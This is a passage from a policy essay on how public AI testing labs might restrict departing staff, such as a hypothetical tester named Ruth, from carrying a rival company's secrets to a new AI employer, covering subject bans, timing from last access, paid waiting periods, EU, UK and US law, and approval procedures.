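A lab could write a matter ban that applies inside those meetings, but it would have to define "matter" carefully. If the matter is the tests Ruth ran on B's model, the ban achieves little, because A is not running those tests. If the matter is B itself, the ban would forbid Ruth from helping A predict B's next release, compare the two companies' unreleased models or attack B's safeguards. This covers the most obvious misuse, and A could comply by giving that work to someone else. But the ban would not stop Ruth from steering A away from a training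 idea that B had abandoned, because she would be working on A's model.

To prevent that, the lab would have to define the matter by subject. For example, it could forbid Ruth from working on training methods for refusals if she had read B's unpublished research on them. She could still test A's models, write evaluations and study other safety problems. A subject ban is easier to follow than a ban on use alone, because Ruth does not have to work out where each of her ideas came from. But it also blocks work she could have done honestly from public sources, so the lab should apply it only to subjects on which she has seen something specific and valuable.

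An employer ban would give B the most protection while it lasted, because Ruth could not accidentally reveal B's secrets in a meeting at A if she did not work there. But it would have to cover all of B's rivals, which could mean almost every job in her field. A former CAISI tester who had seen secrets from two of its five partner companies would have to stay away from all five, because those two are also each other's rivals. A ban covering only the companies whose models Ruth had tested would be narrower, but she could then take B's secrets to any other developer.

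A public lab could bar most testers from work concerning the companies they tested and add a few subject limits based on the access list. Each limit could use the wording of the American rule on trade talks and forbid the person to "aid or advise" a new employer on a listed subject, which would also cover private help. Each limit should allow work for the company that owns the secret.

A lab should ban departing staff from joining rivals only if their knowledge is too extensive to separate from their new work. That may be true of someone who has spent a year studying B's model with full access to its architecture and training records, but it isn't true of a tester who knows two capability scores and one weakness.

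Contact bans still matter for the lab's leaders and for anyone who decides how to publish or rate findings. A former director of testing might have forgotten the technical details of B's model but still be able to get a former deputy to delay a report on A. The American one-year ban on contacting the old department would be useful for that director, especially if the lab extended it to cover helping others make contact. Ruth could have a narrower ban, covering only the companies and tests she worked on, because few people at the lab owe her their jobs.

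## Setting the length, the coverage and the pay

Any ban on what Ruth does at A needs an end date. The American, EU and UN rules mostly use round numbers of one or two years. They run for the same time whether someone last read a rival's training plans a week ago or two years ago. A lab that has kept a list of what Ruth knows can set the length more exactly.

### When the clock should start

A ban can be timed more precisely if it runs from the date the person last had access to sensitive non-public information, instead of the conventional start date, the last working day. The European Ombudsman inspected 54 case files from nine EU agencies and found that one agency had used this method to bar a staff member from a new job for ten months.

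Suppose Ruth tells the lab on 1 January that A has interviewed her, and the lab cuts off her access to B's files that day. She spends three months training new staff and leaves on 31 March. If a ten-month ban starts when she leaves, it ends on 31 January of the following year, when her newest knowledge of B is 13 months old. If it starts when she loses access, it ends on 1 November, seven months after she leaves, and B still gets the ten months of protection that the lab thought necessary.

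The access clock also gives Ruth a reason to report job talks early, because the longer she keeps quiet and goes on reading B's files, the later she can start. Someone who moved to public work a year before resigning would not have to wait.

However, the lab has to define "access". If it means permission to open files, a forgotten login could extend Ruth's restriction by months after she stopped reading them. If it means files she opened, the lab has to rely on logs, which have gaps. A workable rule would count from the date the lab withdrew permission, unless Ruth can show from the records that she stopped reading earlier. The lab should also time the restriction for each company separately, so that recently opening one company's documents doesn't extend a restriction that protects another.

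### From a list of secrets to a number of months

The European Ombudsman says the length of such a ban is a matter of judgement. She suggests that an agency consider the person's seniority, the kind of information they had, their new employer's interests and their new tasks. EU agencies usually set restrictions of between six months and two years. Her account doesn't include the agency's reason for choosing ten months.

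A lab can do better by asking, for each item on its list, whether A could use the information, when it will stop being sensitive, and whether something milder than a ban would deal with it. The ban then lasts until the last item that still needs it stops being sensitive, up to a fixed maximum. The table shows this method applied to Ruth's case, with invented dates. She lost access to B's files on 1 January, and the lab's maximum is ten months from then.

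| What Ruth knows | When it should stop being sensitive | What the lab does |
|---|---|---|
| B's launch plans | At the launch, which B expects in April | Keeps her off A's competing launch until B's |
| How B's unreleased model scored | When B releases the version she tested | Keeps her off work comparing the two models until then, or until 1 November if B never releases it |
| Training methods that B tried and dropped | No clear event | Keeps her off that subject at A until 1 November |
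| The weakness in B's safeguard | When B repairs it, on an unknown date | Relies on her confidentiality duty |
| The lab's hidden test questions | When the lab replaces them | Replaces them before testing A's next model |

On these facts, no item requires Ruth to stay away from A. She could start there as soon as she leaves the lab, provided she avoids a few subjects until November. If she knew too much about B for subject limits to work, she would have to wait the ten months before joining.

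The end date for training methods is the weakest part of the table because it is an estimate. B knows most about how long its methods will stay valuable, but it also gains from a later date, which would keep its rivals' recruits idle for longer. The lab could ask B for the date when B first hands over the documents, before anyone knows who will leave or where they will go. A researcher with no ties to either company could then check B's answer for the lab.

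A waiting period can't deal with the safeguard weakness, which stays dangerous until B fixes it. If the lab counted secrets like this when calculating the waiting period, it could justify one of any length. It should leave them out, rely on the confidentiality duty and press B to fix the weakness.

### What the pace of AI can tell a lab

Some secrets go out of date sooner when progress is fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report from November, that AI time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At that doubling rate, horizons become about 3 times as long in six months, 10 times in twelve and 100 times in two years.

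Suppose Ruth knows that B's unreleased model can finish tasks that take a skilled person 20 hours. A would like to know that today. If the trend continues, the best models a year from now will finish tasks of about 200 hours, and A will learn very little from the old 20-hour score. A two-year ban to protect such a score would be hard to defend.

The growth rate seems fairly reliable. METR bases each task's difficulty on how long people took to do it, and for some tasks few people tried or none succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, included this uncertainty in the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the November figure is equally stable, the multiple after a year lies between about 8 and 13. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a consistent error in the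 human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This matters less here because the argument for a short ban depends on how fast models improve, not on their exact horizons. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a bias that could also change the doubling time.

But a lab can't work out how long a ban should last from this trend, because it measures the progress of models and not the value of a secret. Launch dates and training methods lose their value at very different rates, however fast the field is moving. Rapid progress can also make a secret worth more while it stays secret. Business Today (2025) quoted someone in the industry who compared AI development to a space race, in which a lead of even six months could be crucial.

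The same pace makes waiting harder on the researcher. A former employee of Google DeepMind, Google's AI research lab, asked in the Business Today article, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year? That's forever in AI." Ruth's skills may also go out of date while she waits. Both points favour a short maximum wait, perhaps six months for an ordinary tester and twelve for someone with deep knowledge of a company's training methods. These numbers are a judgement, and the lab should review them every year or so as it learns how quickly its old secrets became public.

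### Who the rule should cover

The lab should decide whom to restrict by what confidential information they saw. The base-pay test in the American one-year contact ban suits a rule about influence, but it would miss too many people who know secrets. *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the European AI Office's call for about 40 contract staff to help enforce the AI Act in 2027, lists paralegals in a lower job category than technology specialists. The paralegals will manage case files and do a preliminary review of evidence. The office also wants operations specialists to sort incoming messages and track its dealings with the AI companies it supervises. People in either of these jobs could end up reading more confidential company documents than a senior policy adviser does.

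Pay is an awkward test for technical staff as well. *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the careers page of Britain's AISI, lists a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance" for technical staff. If the institute copied the American test and counted only base pay, a tester could fall below the threshold while earning more in total than a manager above it.

The European Banking Authority's guidance comes closer to what a lab needs. It treats the risk as particularly acute when someone held a senior role "and/or" had access to non-public information, so access alone can be enough. However, the European Ombudsman reports that the seniority of the new job is also a factor. That makes sense for a banking regulator worried about lobbying, but in the case of a lab, even a junior engineer at A could make good use of B's training methods.

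A rule based on access could cover almost everyone if the lab lets all its staff read everything. If the lab keeps projects separate, as METR does, it will have fewer people to pay after they leave. A system administrator may be able to open every file on the network without ever looking at one, so the lab should restrict them only if there are signs in the logs that they read something sensitive.

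Staff rules may not automatically apply to consultants and people on loan from other organisations, so the lab needs to consider them too. Someone on loan from a company will normally go straight back to it, so a waiting period makes little sense. The lab should instead keep that person away from other companies' secrets from the start.

### The burden on short contracts

Post-employment rules were developed for officials who expected to stay for decades, but the European AI Office is offering its new enforcement staff initial one-year contracts, which it can extend to a total of six years. A one-year employer ban would last as long as the initial contract, but only a sixth as long as six years of service. The EU's duty to give notice of new jobs is milder, but it lasts two years, twice as long as the initial contract.

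These employees may also have no choice about leaving. A permanent official can weigh the ban against an AI company's offer before resigning, but a contract tester whose post runs out has to find other work, and most of the work she is qualified for may be at AI companies. In the call, the office says only that the posts "will be subject to rules on conflicts of interest". The European Ombudsman recommends that agencies set clear criteria for forbidding moves and make sure recruits understand them before they join. That information could easily determine whether someone applies for a one-year contract.

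A lab would do better to keep the length of the ban tied to the secrets, and change who bears the cost, than to scale the ban to length of service. A scale under which a one-year employee waits three months and a six-year employee waits twelve would be kinder, but it would protect B badly, because a new tester can read B's most valuable document in her first week. If the lab decides not to renew a contract, it should pay for any wait it imposes. It could also move the person to non-sensitive work for the last two months of the contract, which would count towards a ban that runs from last access.

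Longer postings make a waiting period shorter relative to the time served. In June 2026, AISI advertised for a new director with a minimum assignment of three years, although according to the advertisement this is only an expectation and binds neither side. A six-month wait after a three-year posting would equal a sixth of the time served.

### Paying people to wait

The lab doesn't need to pay Ruth if she can join A and only has to avoid certain subjects, but she needs an income if it keeps her out of A altogether. Under the usual arrangement, which British employers call garden leave, the employee stays on the payroll but does no work and cannot start the new job until the period ends.

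The cost depends mainly on how many departing staff the lab pays to wait before starting a new job. For example, a hypothetical lab loses 50 of its 200 staff each year, 15 of them to AI companies. It makes those 15 wait six months and pays them at their salary of £120,000 a year. That costs £60,000 per person, or £900,000 a year in total. On average, between seven and eight people would be drawing a salary without working at any one time.

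| How the invented lab applies the rule | Annual cost in salaries |
|---|---|
| Six months for all 15 | £900,000 |
| Twelve months for all 15 | £1.8 million |
| Six months from last access, two of which they spend on other work before leaving | £600,000 |
| Six months for the five with the deepest knowledge, and subject limits for the other ten | £300,000 |

Pension contributions could add considerably to the cost. If the invented lab matched AISI's contribution of 28.97% of base salary on the full £120,000, the figure in the first row would rise by about £260,000. Even a few cases would be a noticeable expense for a small lab. Three six-month waits at this salary would cost roughly $240,000, more than 2% of CAISI's annual budget of $10 million.

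Public pay during the wait would replace only a small part of what the researcher's new job offers. The salary range for the British institute's new director was £100,000 to £162,500. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) found AI Office jobs advertised at $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax to pay, and reported that technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. If A offered Ruth $1 million a year, a six-month delay would cost her $500,000, of which the invented lab would replace about $80,000. That would cover her living expenses, but she would still lose more than $400,000.

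The lab is unlikely to have the money to cover the difference. Company A could cover it with a signing bonus, and the lab might allow this on condition that Ruth does no work for A and discusses nothing technical with its staff until the wait is over. Company B benefits most from the delay and might offer to pay, but then Ruth would be taking money from a company whose models she had judged. If AI companies contribute at all, they should pay into a common fund that the lab controls, at a rate that doesn't depend on who leaves or what the tests found.

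Paying people during a ban also makes the lab more careful about imposing one. An unpaid ban costs the lab nothing, so a cautious official has little reason not to impose a long one. If each month costs £10,000, someone has to justify paying for a sixth. Some people may falsely claim to be joining an AI company to get half a year's salary, so the lab should ask for a signed offer. It should also let the person start early if it later decides that the secret no longer needs protecting.

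### What the law allows

A public lab isn't completely free to choose these terms. Article 15 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to choose an occupation and the right to work, and the European Ombudsman says that EU bodies must balance any restriction against these rights. The Charter doesn't set a maximum length, but a ban tied to particular secrets, with an end date for each, would be much easier to justify than a standard one-year ban for everyone.

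In Britain, a contract term that keeps someone from working for a competitor after they leave is a restraint of trade. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) explains that such a term is unenforceable unless the employer can show that it is reasonable. Courts are likely to accept a restriction of more than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances. A British lab that wrote an employer ban into its contracts would need to be able to show that the ban was reasonable.

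Many people comply with clauses that a court might reject. About 5 million employees in Great Britain have a non-compete clause, typically lasting around six months. In a YouGov survey cited by the Department for Business and Trade, about half of respondents thought their employer would probably enforce one, and a worker who goes to court and loses generally has to pay the other side's legal costs. A lab could therefore get staff to comply with a two-year ban that it could not enforce, but a public body should not take advantage of this.

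British law on non-compete clauses is also about to change. On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced legislation on the clauses, and said in a speech the same day that he wanted Britain to become the world's leading innovation nation (*PM speech at the Innovation Nation Summit*, 2026). The legislation is meant to stop the clauses acting as a "drag on innovation", according to Crane (2026) in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*, a note from the barristers' chambers 11KBW. The Budget later that month gave employers little further detail, Law360 reported in *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

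Companies may simply switch to garden leave, as Ward-Brennan (2026) predicts in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, an opinion column in City AM. That would leave the paid waiting period as the obvious tool for a public lab. But Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, described an open letter from the AI start-up Inherent Labs, signed by 20 founders, that called for an end to garden leave and long notice periods as well as non-competes. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said that the government will look at long notice periods too. A lab that expects to rely on paid waiting periods should ask ministers now whether the new law will cover public bodies.

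Other European countries regulate both pay and coverage. France, Germany and Italy require employers to compensate workers for the period of a non-compete. Austria and Luxembourg ban non-competes for people below a salary threshold, and the British working paper includes a threshold among its options. A threshold is meant to protect lower-paid workers, but it would conflict with a rule based on access. A lab could impose a non-compete on a well-paid tester who had seen one capability score, but not on a paralegal paid below the threshold who had read B's entire case file. The lab would have to rely on the paralegal's confidentiality duty and on subject-specific restrictions.

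In the United States, California, North Dakota and Oklahoma ban non-compete clauses. California's ban matters most because so many AI companies are based there. It makes these clauses void, so a lab could not rely on a signed promise not to work for those companies. A restriction in a federal statute such as section 207 does not depend on a contract, but Congress would have to pass a new restriction to bar testers from working for particular firms.

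The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a nationwide ban on nearly all non-competes in April 2024, but a federal court in Texas set it aside that August, before it could take effect. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025 and opened a public inquiry into non-competes the same month, according to the Department for Business and Trade. Whether a non-compete is enforceable in the United States therefore still depends largely on the state.

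### Google DeepMind's waiting periods

The best-known waiting periods in AI are at a private company, Google DeepMind. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) reported that DeepMind was using non-competes to keep some staff from joining rivals, especially people on important projects such as its Gemini models. Six months was common, according to Business Today, and some senior researchers had to take a year of paid garden leave. Google defended its terms as standard. DeepMind is based in London, where a court may uphold such a clause if it is reasonable.

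The reported clauses have not stopped people moving to competitors. Of those who left DeepMind in the 12 months before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to figures from the research firm Zeki in Fortune (2026). The figures don't cover how many of these people had a non-compete, how long they waited, or how many colleagues stayed because of one. The clauses were presumably meant to delay moves rather than prevent them, and a public lab's restriction would succeed if a researcher's secrets were a year old by the time they joined a rival.

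### Whether restrictions put recruits off

Nobody seems to have measured how many people turn down jobs at public AI labs because of these rules. The European Ombudsman warns that restrictions may discourage people in fields such as law, finance and technology from working for the EU, but gives no figures.

Research on non-competes in private companies mostly covers people who already have the job. The Department for Business and Trade cites a 2019 study which found that stricter enforcement made employees more likely to stay, especially in knowledge-intensive occupations, and less likely to join young start-ups. A 2021 study found that stricter enforcement reduced earnings by as much as 4%. The first result might appeal to a lab that keeps losing staff, but neither study shows how many good candidates would refuse to sign.

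In the earlier British survey work, most employees with a non-compete had known about it before they signed, and few of those had tried to negotiate. This suggests that many people don't regard the clause as a reason to refuse a job. However, people who refused a job because of the clause would not be among the employees with one. AI researchers also have far more choice of jobs than most workers, so a clause that an office worker ignores might matter a great deal to someone with three other offers.

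The British institute and the EU's AI Office can be roughly compared, since both have rules that let officials delay or forbid a move. Transformer reported in 2025 that the British institute had grown quickly to around 250 people (about 200 according to its June 2026 advertisement), while the AI Office was struggling to fill important posts. At least two AI Office staff had moved to the British institute that year. Transformer attributed the AI Office's difficulties to low pay, hiring that took months, and a requirement for EU citizenship. The British institute could pay more than normal civil service rates and hire technical staff of almost any nationality. Since both labs had post-employment rules, those rules are unlikely to explain much of the difference in recruitment, though they could have reduced applications to both.

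Researchers may care more about limits on publishing than about a waiting period. Fortune reports that DeepMind now adds about two researchers and engineers for every one who leaves, down from roughly 12. Zeki's researchers noted that the decline coincided with tighter rules on publishing, which may have made the lab less attractive to people who care about research. Non-competes or rivals' larger salaries could also explain the decline. But a public lab can't compete on pay, and the British institute advertises the chance to publish as a benefit of working there. If a public lab has to choose, it may lose fewer candidates by making them wait six months before joining a rival than by stopping them from publishing while they work at the lab.

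A lab could get better evidence from its own hiring by stating the likely restriction in each job advertisement, including the maximum length and the pay, and asking people who turn down an offer why. If it introduced the rule for some teams before others, it could also compare how many candidates accepted offers from each group.

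## Deciding on a particular move

Once Ruth has a written offer from A, someone at the lab has to apply its general rules to her case. An AI Office researcher would have to give notice and wait for a decision, and a British civil servant who had seen a rival's secrets would have to apply for permission. In the United States she would probably not have to ask anyone. Few US agencies go beyond the government-wide restrictions. The Federal Trade Commission did, but it abolished its clearance procedure in September 2026.

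The Federal Trade Commission's *Rules of Practice* (2026) explained that the agency's approval procedure duplicated other laws and made it harder to recruit economists and technologists. The agency also feared that the procedure could protect wrongdoers, because it had to approve any request it lacked the information to refuse, and the former employee might then use the approval as a defence against a charge under section 207. A public lab can't do much about the recruitment problem except decide quickly and fairly. It can avoid protecting wrongdoers by never approving a move just because it knows too little to refuse it, and by stating in each decision that approval doesn't settle whether the move is legal.

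### From application to decision

AI Office staff follow the European Commission's procedure, which the European Ombudsman sets out. The person applies to the Commission's human resources department, which asks each department where they worked in their last three years to describe their tasks. It also asks the person's direct superior for a reasoned opinion on whether the new job would conflict with the Commission's interests. For senior staff, the responsible commissioner's office also gives an opinion.

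The human resources department then drafts a decision and sends it to the Commission's Secretariat-General and Legal Service for comments. Next it consults the Joint Committee, which includes members chosen by the staff's representatives. If the department plans to forbid or restrict the job, the person can respond before it adopts the final decision.

An AI lab could follow the same order, but it would need more than the new job's title, since "member of technical staff" could mean almost anything at an AI company. Some EU agencies ask for the formal job description or the vacancy notice. A lab could also ask A which team Ruth would join and what she would work on in her first year. If A doesn't want to reveal its plans, it could instead promise to keep her off the subjects the lab is worried about.

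The Ombudsman considers it essential to consult the line manager early, because the manager is usually best placed to compare the old job with the new one. Not every agency requires this. At an AI lab, the manager's account needs checking against the access records, since Ruth may have read files for another team. The manager may also have personal reasons to help or obstruct her, so the ethics office should write the assessment itself.

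Under Cabinet Office guidance, British officials treat a return to a former profession as a mitigating factor. This makes sense if the concern is that a company is rewarding an official for past favours. If Ruth had worked at A before joining the lab, A would have an obvious innocent reason to hire her back. But she would still know just as much about B, so a lab should give this factor little weight when the concern is secrets.

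Ruth's reply to the draft may correct mistakes nobody else would notice, such as listing a file she never opened or setting a condition that would rule out most of the job. EU law gives staff a right to be heard before a decision that harms them, but the Ombudsman found that some agencies don't systematically let them comment. Only three of the 15 agencies the Ombudsman examined had explicit rules requiring them to tell staff that they could challenge the decision, and four others said they would consider it.

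The final decision should give a reason for each condition, and the lab should keep the decision on file with the supporting evidence. The EU's securities markets agency puts the notice, the assessments, the Joint Committee's opinion, the person's comments and the decision in a single file. The lab then has to tell the new employer about the conditions, or a manager at A could unknowingly assign Ruth forbidden work. British departments must tell the new employer, and several EU agencies also do.

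### The 30-day limit and late notices

Under Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations, the institution has 30 working days to announce its decision after a person gives notice of a new job. If it misses the deadline, its silence counts as acceptance. The Commission therefore expects people to give notice at least 30 working days before they start.

If a notice is vague, officials could spend much of that time asking what the job involves. Some agencies suspend the deadline until they have the missing information, and others don't start counting until the notice is complete. The Ombudsman accepts either method. An AI lab should use one of them, because otherwise a person could get approval by answering questions slowly.

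Suppose Ruth gives notice on 20 March that she will start at A on 1 April. The lab has until about 1 May to decide. Under the Ombudsman's guidelines, it should tell her to wait for formal approval, if she hasn't already started, and remind her of the rules. In practice, agencies respond to late notices inconsistently. One told the Ombudsman that it takes disciplinary action only if the delay leads to a conflict of interest that nobody has dealt with. Another said its options were limited, especially once the activity had taken place.

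On the day a late notice arrives, an AI lab should suspend any access Ruth still has to B's files. If she has already started at A, the lab should send her and A temporary conditions within a day or two and replace them when it has finished the assessment.

Under the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, applicants in Britain must not accept or announce a job before they have approval, and departments don't normally accept retrospective applications. But if a department refuses to consider a late application, the person may already be in the new job with no conditions specific to it. The Civil Service Commission, which advises on the most senior cases, has developed a method for considering retrospective applications, according to its head (Stuart, 2026). A lab should also consider late applications, and deal with the lateness separately as misconduct.

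The institution can also be slow. Stuart reported that the Commission was taking about 11 working days to give provisional advice on ordinary paid jobs, but that these applications also spent 41 days with other bodies. She warned that long waits can discourage people from engaging with the process. A lab should be able to decide much faster if it keeps its access records up to date and has standard conditions ready, because it won't have to reconstruct three years of work from memory.

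### The European Ombudsman's 2026 inquiry

The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in July 2025 into how EU agencies handle moves to outside jobs, and closed it on 20 April 2026. She reviewed the policies of 15 agencies and asked them for lists of cases from January 2023 to June 2025. Her team inspected 54 files from nine of the agencies. Of those files, 34 were notices from former staff about new jobs or other activities, eight were requests to do outside work during unpaid leave, and 12 concerned former board members.

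The agencies refused only one of the 34 notices. The person wanted to join a company that had a contract with their agency. The agency feared the move would cast doubt on its decisions about that contract. The agencies approved the rest, several with restrictions such as a ban on lobbying the person's former agency or working on their old files. The Ombudsman apparently does not count the ten-month ban as a refusal, since it only delayed the job.

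About half of the 34 moves were to the private sector, so the agencies refused roughly one in 17 of those. This could mean that conditions are usually enough, that agencies are reluctant to refuse, or that people who expect a refusal never apply. The Ombudsman asked mainly about senior and managerial staff and inspected only a sample of files, so her figures can't show how often agencies refuse ordinary specialists, who would be the closest match for AI testers.

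The agencies approved all eight requests for work during unpaid leave, some with restrictions. Most of that work was for EU bodies or international organisations. A tester who used unpaid leave to try out a job at an AI company would be a much harder case, because she might come back and test a competitor's model. None of the agencies explicitly gave staff on leave a chance to comment on a draft restriction.

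Former board members mostly went to the private sector, and only seven of the 15 agencies had rules for such moves. National authorities appoint and employ many of these board members, so an agency may only be able to recommend a restriction to the national authority. In one case, an agency recommended a waiting period and the authority imposed it. A public AI lab with part-time advisers from universities or companies would have a similar problem unless it wrote restrictions into their terms of appointment.

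Only four agencies had provisions for monitoring whether people complied after they left: the European Banking Authority, its counterpart for insurance and pensions, the European Food Safety Authority, and the agency that supports Europe's telecoms regulators. The food safety agency searches online for former senior staff by name and sends them reminders every six months for two years. The European Banking Authority relies on people's former line managers to notice changes, and sends a reminder after a year.

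These checks might reveal that Ruth had moved from A's testing team to its training team, but not what she told her colleagues. To learn that, the lab would have to rely on Ruth and A, and it could ask both to confirm at set intervals that she had kept to her conditions.

The Ombudsman's guidelines cover the whole process. Agencies should:

- set clear criteria for forbidding a move, and make sure recruits understand them before joining
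- consider removing access or reassigning work as soon as they learn that someone intends to leave
- consult the line manager early, and let the person comment on any proposed restriction
- give reasons for the decision and explain how to challenge it
- give the person a list of the matters they may not work on
- send the conditions to the new employer, and to current staff who need to know them
- publish information about the approved moves of former senior staff soon after each decision
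- monitor compliance, including with the duty of confidentiality, and investigate suspected breaches promptly.

A list of barred files works best for someone whose new employer might handle the same files, such as a lawyer moving to a firm with a case before the agency. Ruth's list would also have to include subjects.

The guidelines are not binding law, but Anjinho (2026) wrote in her *Letter from the European Ombudsman to the Chief Executive* of the European Defence Agency that she intends to apply them to future complaints. They address EU agencies, so they don't directly cover the AI Office. However, 14 of the 15 agencies told her they had adopted the Commission's rules on outside jobs, and in earlier inquiries she examined how the Commission itself handled such moves.

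### Who decides in Britain

Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the jobs that former ministers and the most senior officials wanted to take. Its advice had no basis in law, and a former chair called it "toothless", according to the Institute for Government's *Jobs after government*. The government abolished the committee and gave its work on former ministers to the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards. On 13 October, the Civil Service Commission, which already regulated civil service recruitment, took over cases involving officials at director general level and above and special advisers of equivalent rank. The prime minister makes the final decision in most cases involving officials.

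The reform changed very little for people like Ruth. Departments still decide applications from everyone below director general, which Stuart (2025) described in *Advising on exits* as the vast majority. If Ruth worked at the AI Security Institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) would decide whether she could join A. DSIT also negotiates partnerships with AI companies. In February 2025, for example, it led the government's signing of a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic. Its officials might find it awkward to stop such a partner from hiring someone.

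The Civil Service Commission can now audit how departments handle lower grades, which provides an outside check after decisions are made. By February 2026 it had held initial talks with 14 departments and the Scottish Government, and it planned to review their 2025–26 applications for inconsistencies. The Commission announced in April, in *Advising on exits* (2026), that the audits had started and would feed into a review of the rules, due to finish in the autumn.

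### British officials who joined Anthropic

DSIT publishes summaries of its decisions on senior staff, including two officials who joined Anthropic in 2025. The table compares these two with three others who left the department.

| Former post | New employer | Left | Started | Published limits on contact with government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deputy director, AI international policy | Anthropic | 28 February 2025 | 18 March 2025 | No engagement for three months; one-year lobbying limit with exceptions |
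| Director, AI opportunities and AI policy | Nscale, a data centre company | 1 June 2025 | Not yet confirmed | One-year lobbying limit with exceptions |
| Head of AI engineering | Anthropic | 1 December 2025 | 2 December 2025 | None |
| Director of communications | England and Wales Cricket Board | 31 January 2026 | 16 February 2026 | One-year lobbying limit with exceptions |
| Head of AI incubation | Tony Blair Institute, a think tank | 31 March 2026 | 13 April 2026 | One-year lobbying limit with exceptions |

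The head of AI engineering joined Anthropic's technical staff the day after leaving government. DSIT published three conditions on the move. For the rest of their government service, the official had to stay out of commercial discussions that could involve Anthropic. They could not disclose privileged information from government, or use it to benefit themselves or the company. For two years, they also had to check the rules before accepting any other job. The published entry contains no waiting period or lobbying ban.

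A communications director who went to work for a cricket board faced a lobbying limit, but an engineer who joined a leading AI company did not. DSIT (2026) and its earlier publication do not include reasons for individual decisions. The difference makes sense if the department was mainly concerned with influence, because a communications director is more likely than an engineer to deal with government in the new job.

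The deputy director's conditions were stricter. DSIT immediately removed the deputy director from all live policy discussions and told them not to engage with the British government for three months after leaving. They started at Anthropic 18 days after leaving, so the restriction covered more than two months of the new job. For a year, they also could not lobby for policies that would benefit Anthropic in particular, or lobby to win it business, funding or contracts.

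The exceptions to this limit were broad. The deputy director could maintain relationships with government, share Anthropic's research, and work on every part of the February 2025 memorandum. They could also work with government wherever its interests and Anthropic's were "aligned", but nothing indicated who would decide that. The department presumably wanted to keep cooperating with the company. But a former official could honestly believe that a policy good for Anthropic was also good for Britain, and officials who disagreed would find little in the wording to support them.

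Neither entry mentions work on unreleased models, so these decisions don't show how DSIT would treat a tester. If DSIT gave Ruth the same three conditions as the head of AI engineering, B would have to rely on the one about privileged information. That condition has no end date and covers use as well as disclosure, so it is stronger than many of the older secrecy rules. But its published wording is standard and names no company or subject, so Ruth would have to work out for herself what it meant at A.

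ACOBA's letters on two other people who joined Anthropic contain much more reasoning. The first, *Business Appointment Application* (2025), concerned a former chief of staff at 10 Downing Street who wanted a job in the company's external affairs team. The committee saw little risk that the job was a reward, because he had attended only one meeting with Anthropic, as an observer, and had not taken part in any decision specific to the company. It was more concerned about his influence in government and his knowledge of policy, although more than 11 months had passed since he left.

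The committee imposed six conditions. Five of them lasted for two years from his last day in government, so they had about 13 months left. They included bans on advising Anthropic about policies he had helped develop and on any engagement with the British government on the company's behalf. Anthropic agreed in writing to comply and said that other senior staff would handle lobbying.

In September 2025 ACOBA advised on a part-time role at Anthropic for a former prime minister. The 14 months since he last had access to government information counted in his favour, but ACOBA thought it hard to show that everything he had known was obsolete. It therefore limited the role to advice on strategy, economics and geopolitics that did not conflict with his time in office. Anthropic confirmed it had set up internal procedures to ensure compliance.

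A lab could copy the structure of these letters, which set out the facts, identify the risks and then match conditions to those risks. It would have to change the contents, because both letters focus on policy knowledge and influence, and neither identifies a competitor's trade secrets as a specific risk.

### Moves that the public can't see

British departments publish summaries of decisions about deputy directors and directors, and the Civil Service Commission publishes its advice on more senior people. The rules don't require anyone to publish decisions about lower grades, and otherwise keep the process confidential. So a researcher below deputy director could move from the AI Security Institute to an AI company without appearing in any published decision, and DSIT's tables can't show how many testers have done so, or on what terms.

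EU rules require publication only for former senior staff. The Ombudsman found that one agency took "senior staff" to mean only its executive director, which she said made the measure largely ineffective.

A lab has good reasons not to publish the name and next employer of every junior researcher. It could instead publish yearly totals of how many staff left, how many joined AI companies, and how many had to wait or avoid certain subjects. These totals would provide some of the missing evidence on how often testers move to the industry. The lab should also tell B privately when someone who knows B's secrets joins a competitor, and describe the protections in general terms. B might guess who the person is, so the lab should warn staff about this practice when it hires them.

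### A decision for Ruth

Suppose that on 1 January Ruth tells the lab about her interview with A and loses access to B's files. On 10 February she submits A's written offer and a job description. She would start on 1 April, and her main task would be to test whether A's models can resist attempts to get past their safeguards. The application is complete, so under a 30-working-day limit the lab must decide by 24 March.

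Her manager reports that she tested B's safeguards and measured the capabilities of its unreleased model. The manager had forgotten that she also read B's unpublished research on training models to refuse dangerous requests, but the access records show it. The lab sends her a draft that would bar her from "all work on refusals" until November.

Ruth replies that she couldn't do the job under that condition, because testing safeguards means checking what a model refuses to do. She is right, and B's secret concerns how to train a model, so the lab narrows the condition to training methods. On 20 March it approves the move with the following conditions.

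| Condition | Ends | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth may not work on any A launch that competes with B's next model. | When B launches the model, or on 1 November if that is earlier | She knows B's launch plans, and A could time its own launch to spoil B's. |
| She may not help A compare its models with B's unreleased model. | When B releases the version she tested, or on 1 November if that is earlier | She knows how B's model scored and could not reliably ignore it. |
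| She may not work on methods for training refusals, or advise anyone at A about them. | 1 November | She read B's record of methods it tried and dropped. The ban covers private advice because she could save A months of work with one remark. |
| She may not disclose or use the method that defeats B's safeguard. | When the lab confirms in writing that B has repaired it in every version still in use | Anyone could misuse the method, so a delay in joining A would not help. |
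| She may not contact the lab, or help others contact it, to influence its testing of A's or B's models. | 31 March of the following year | She knows who makes these decisions. This is about influence, so the year starts on her last working day. |
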